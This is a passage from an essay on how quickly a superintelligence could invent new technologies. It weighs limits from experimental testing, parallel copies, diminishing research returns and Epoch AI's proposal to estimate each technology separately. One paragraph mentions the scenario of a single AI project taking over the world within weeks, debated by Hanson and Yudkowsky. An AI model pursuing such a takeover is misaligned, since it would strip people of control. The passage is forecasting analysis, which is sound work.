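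General relativity is also a theory, not a device. Einstein did not have to purify a material or make a part that lasted, so his success is weak evidence about how much experimental work an inventor could avoid.

### How faster thinking changes the total time

Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to show how waiting limits the benefit of speed. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast would cut the travel time to 0.2 hours, so the whole trip would take 1.2 hours, 2.5 times faster than before. Even instant travel would leave an hour in the shop, so no vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster.

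In general, if a fraction p of the time goes on something that becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar point about research in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

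Suppose an invention takes ten steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each step includes some thinking and some testing. The numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

| Thinking per step | Testing per step | Total at human speed | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Testing also 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 10 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
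| 3 months | 9 months | 10 years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 9 months | 1 day | 7.5 years | 13 days | 6 days |

When each test takes three months, the ten tests take two and a half years, no matter how fast the inventor thinks. When each takes nine months, thinking 1,000 times faster saves only a quarter of the total time. But when each takes a day, as it might for software, the same speedup cuts the total from seven and a half years to 13 days.

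In every case the designer goes through the same ten steps in the same order, because each step depends on earlier ones. This dependence does not determine how quickly the designer can complete them. Showing that the pace would stay close to the human one requires evidence about how long the tests take, which a list of inventions that each relied on the last does not provide.

Better thinking could also make some tests unnecessary. In the case with nine months of thinking and three months of testing per step, suppose the designer can predict five of the ten results well enough to skip those tests. If the remaining tests run three times faster, the invention takes about five months instead of ten years.

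Mistakes can add up when a designer skips tests and relies on predictions. If each prediction has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the predictions are independent, five predictions will all be right about 77 percent of the time. For 50 predictions, the chance falls to about 8 percent. If any are wrong, the designer has to work out which ones.

### Many copies working in parallel

*Think Twice* suggests that an AI system could copy itself thousands or millions of times to speed up research. This would help a great deal with work that divides into independent parts, such as testing 10,000 possible drugs, but less with work in which each step depends on the one before. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky himself said that a hundred times as many people achieve far less than the original group would if it worked a hundred times as long.

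Copies can sometimes avoid the chain of tests, though. Suppose each of the ten tests has two possible results, and each result determines how to build the next part. A designer could prepare a device for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results and test them all at once, replacing ten rounds of testing with one. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest taking the ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever is right.

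This becomes impractical if there are many possibilities. Ten steps with ten possible results each would require 10 billion devices. It also fails if nobody thought of the actual result. In December 1947, the oxide layer on Walter Brattain's germanium had washed off, but he believed it was still there, so he had no reason to prepare for its absence.

*Think Twice* presents the Second World War as evidence that extra people and money can speed up invention, but the war is better evidence that they can speed up development. The paper lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as inventions of those six years. But Frank Whittle had the idea for his jet engine in 1929, a German jet aircraft flew a few days before the war began, and Britain already had working radar stations. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years after chemists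 discovered fission, partly because it worked on two bomb materials, uranium and plutonium, at the same time instead of waiting to see which would succeed. This parallel work saved a lot of time, even though only humans were doing it.

### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. His example in the debate is Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who realised by 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools and then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have made much difference, because such tools also need thousands of smaller insights,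 which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He gave another example in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He recalled a graph in which the performance of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800 rises fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps account for only a small part of the total improvement.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools could speed up only a small part of the work. If a tool brings a 50 percent improvement in something that makes up 5 percent of a team's performance, the team improves by only 2.5 percent. If that thing makes up half of the team's performance, the team improves by 25 percent and has a better chance of finding the next improvement. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste text, but he could not improve the parts of the brain that produce good sentences and arguments. An AI system that redesigned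 itself might be able to improve the equivalent parts of itself.

Hanson's evidence seems sound, but it doesn't show how quickly small gains can accumulate. Many copies of an AI system could use and revise a piece of software day and night, and might collect thousands of small insights in a week. They could not do the same with locomotives, because someone has to build each new version and run it until something breaks.

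Hanson also gives the claim about limits less support than he first appears to. In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he agreed that growth could be very fast on a world scale. He mainly doubted that it could be local enough for a single project to take over the world within weeks.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom De Vries quotes in *Until Its Time Comes*, also stresses the role of the community. He holds that self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. In a 2017 essay that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet similarly wrote that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that our environment is currently what holds us back.

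One difficulty with this view is that a million AI systems sharing their results would resemble a civilisation more than an individual. Yudkowsky, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), adds that machines can sometimes recreate what a civilisation has learned. Human players of the board game Go learn from stronger players and a large store of past games. AlphaGo also started from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and within three days reached a level far above any human. However, Go suits a machine unusually well because its rules are completely known and a computer can play a whole game without waiting for anything in the physical world.

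### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He cites evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that research has become less productive. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research, the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and manufacturers kept doubling the capacity of chips only by spending far more on labour and equipment.

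The drug figures probably exaggerate how much harder good ideas have become to find, because regulators also demand more evidence than they did in the 1950s. These requirements still cause delays, which a superintelligence might face too, but the delays come from society's rules rather than from nature.

Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate. Even if he is right, a superintelligence built more slowly might still invent quickly. His evidence does suggest that it would need more effort for each new result. But companies could increase a population of AI systems 18-fold much faster than they could train 18 times as many engineers. They would have more trouble increasing the number of laboratories and factories that quickly.

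Chollet had tried to model the problem in 2012, in *The Singularity is not coming*. He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrive one after another and choose the discoveries that give them the most impact for a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher gets 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that progress in a field stays linear only if resources grow exponentially, and that a self-improving AI with fixed resources would slow almost to a stop.

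Chollet's conclusion depends on whether the impact of each discovery falls faster than the time needed to make it. If each discovery has 20 percent less impact than the last but takes half as long to make, progress speeds up by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each time. If it takes only 10 percent less time, progress slows to 0.8/0.9, or about 89 percent of the previous rate. Chollet assumed that the total knowledge available to speed up the machine was limited, so progress had to slow eventually. He admitted that he had no data for the model. He noted that inventions such as the transistor open up new fields, but assumed that these also become harder to find.

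Even if Chollet is right about the long run, his model allows fast early progress, provided there are enough large discoveries to make. A superintelligence could therefore go far beyond human designers before it slowed down.

### Effects nobody has discovered yet

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the house. People in 1517 didn't know how pressure affects temperature, so even with the complete design they could not have seen in advance why it would work. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might surprise people in the same way.

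If he is right, nobody can reliably list what a superintelligence could build, because the list would leave out devices based on unknown effects. The example shows how useful an undiscovered effect can be. But people learned how gases behave by experimenting with pumps and other equipment, so the example gives no reason to think anyone could have found this effect by thinking alone.

*Think Twice* argues that a better thinker might need much less data than people expect. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture 6 pixels wide and 7 high, which contains about 168 bits of information. But they had presumably all seen portraits of him, and someone who knows 8,000 faces needs only about 13 bits to pick one. No amount of skill would let that person draw a stranger's face from a picture that small.

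Scientific evidence can work in a similar way. If a superintelligence can list the plausible theories, a few old measurements may be enough to choose between them. Discovering an effect unlike anything on the list probably requires an experiment with an unexpected result. A superintelligence could still design experiments more likely to produce surprises, and it might be less likely to ignore them. After John Tyndall saw a mould's effect on bacteria in 1876, more than sixty years passed before anyone had a usable drug.

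### Estimating each technology separately

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects much faster progress than Kelly does. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, she predicts that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at near light speed. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. It is less sure that many brilliant workers would be enough to build such technologies in a couple of years, because hardly anyone has studied how hard each one would be to develop.

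It therefore proposed in July 2026 that researchers study one technology at a time. They would first define it precisely, for example as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies. Next they would state their assumptions about AI, including how many systems there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Then they would estimate the time or resources those systems would need.

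Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production. Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. Construction might then cause much less delay than it does today, although Binder assumes that the robots already exist and work well.

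Cotra's spacecraft shows why the details matter. At 90 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. Even with a perfectly efficient engine, a one-tonne craft would need almost a fifth of the energy the world uses in a year to reach that speed. A superintelligence could not reduce the energy needed for a given mass and speed, but it could build a one-gram probe, which would need a millionth as much. It could test the engine near Earth, but a probe sent to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take almost five years to arrive, and its first signal from there would take more than four years to come back.

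One objection is that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. If these could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter systems could too. Concluding that they couldn't would not rule it out for a superintelligence, which might find a route that a billion experts would miss. Epoch AI replies that this conclusion would at least show which abilities the disagreement depends on.

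Such estimates could be wrong in either direction, because they can be based only on known effects. They may leave out a much quicker route, or problems like the trapped electrons that spoiled William Shockley's first design. They would still distinguish between technologies that are grouped together in the general argument. A superintelligence could prove a theorem entirely on a computer, but if it invented a treatment for ageing in an afternoon, doctors might need decades to find out whether it lengthened patients' lives. Doctors could find out sooner by measuring damage in patients' cells, but only if they already knew which kinds of damage shorten life.
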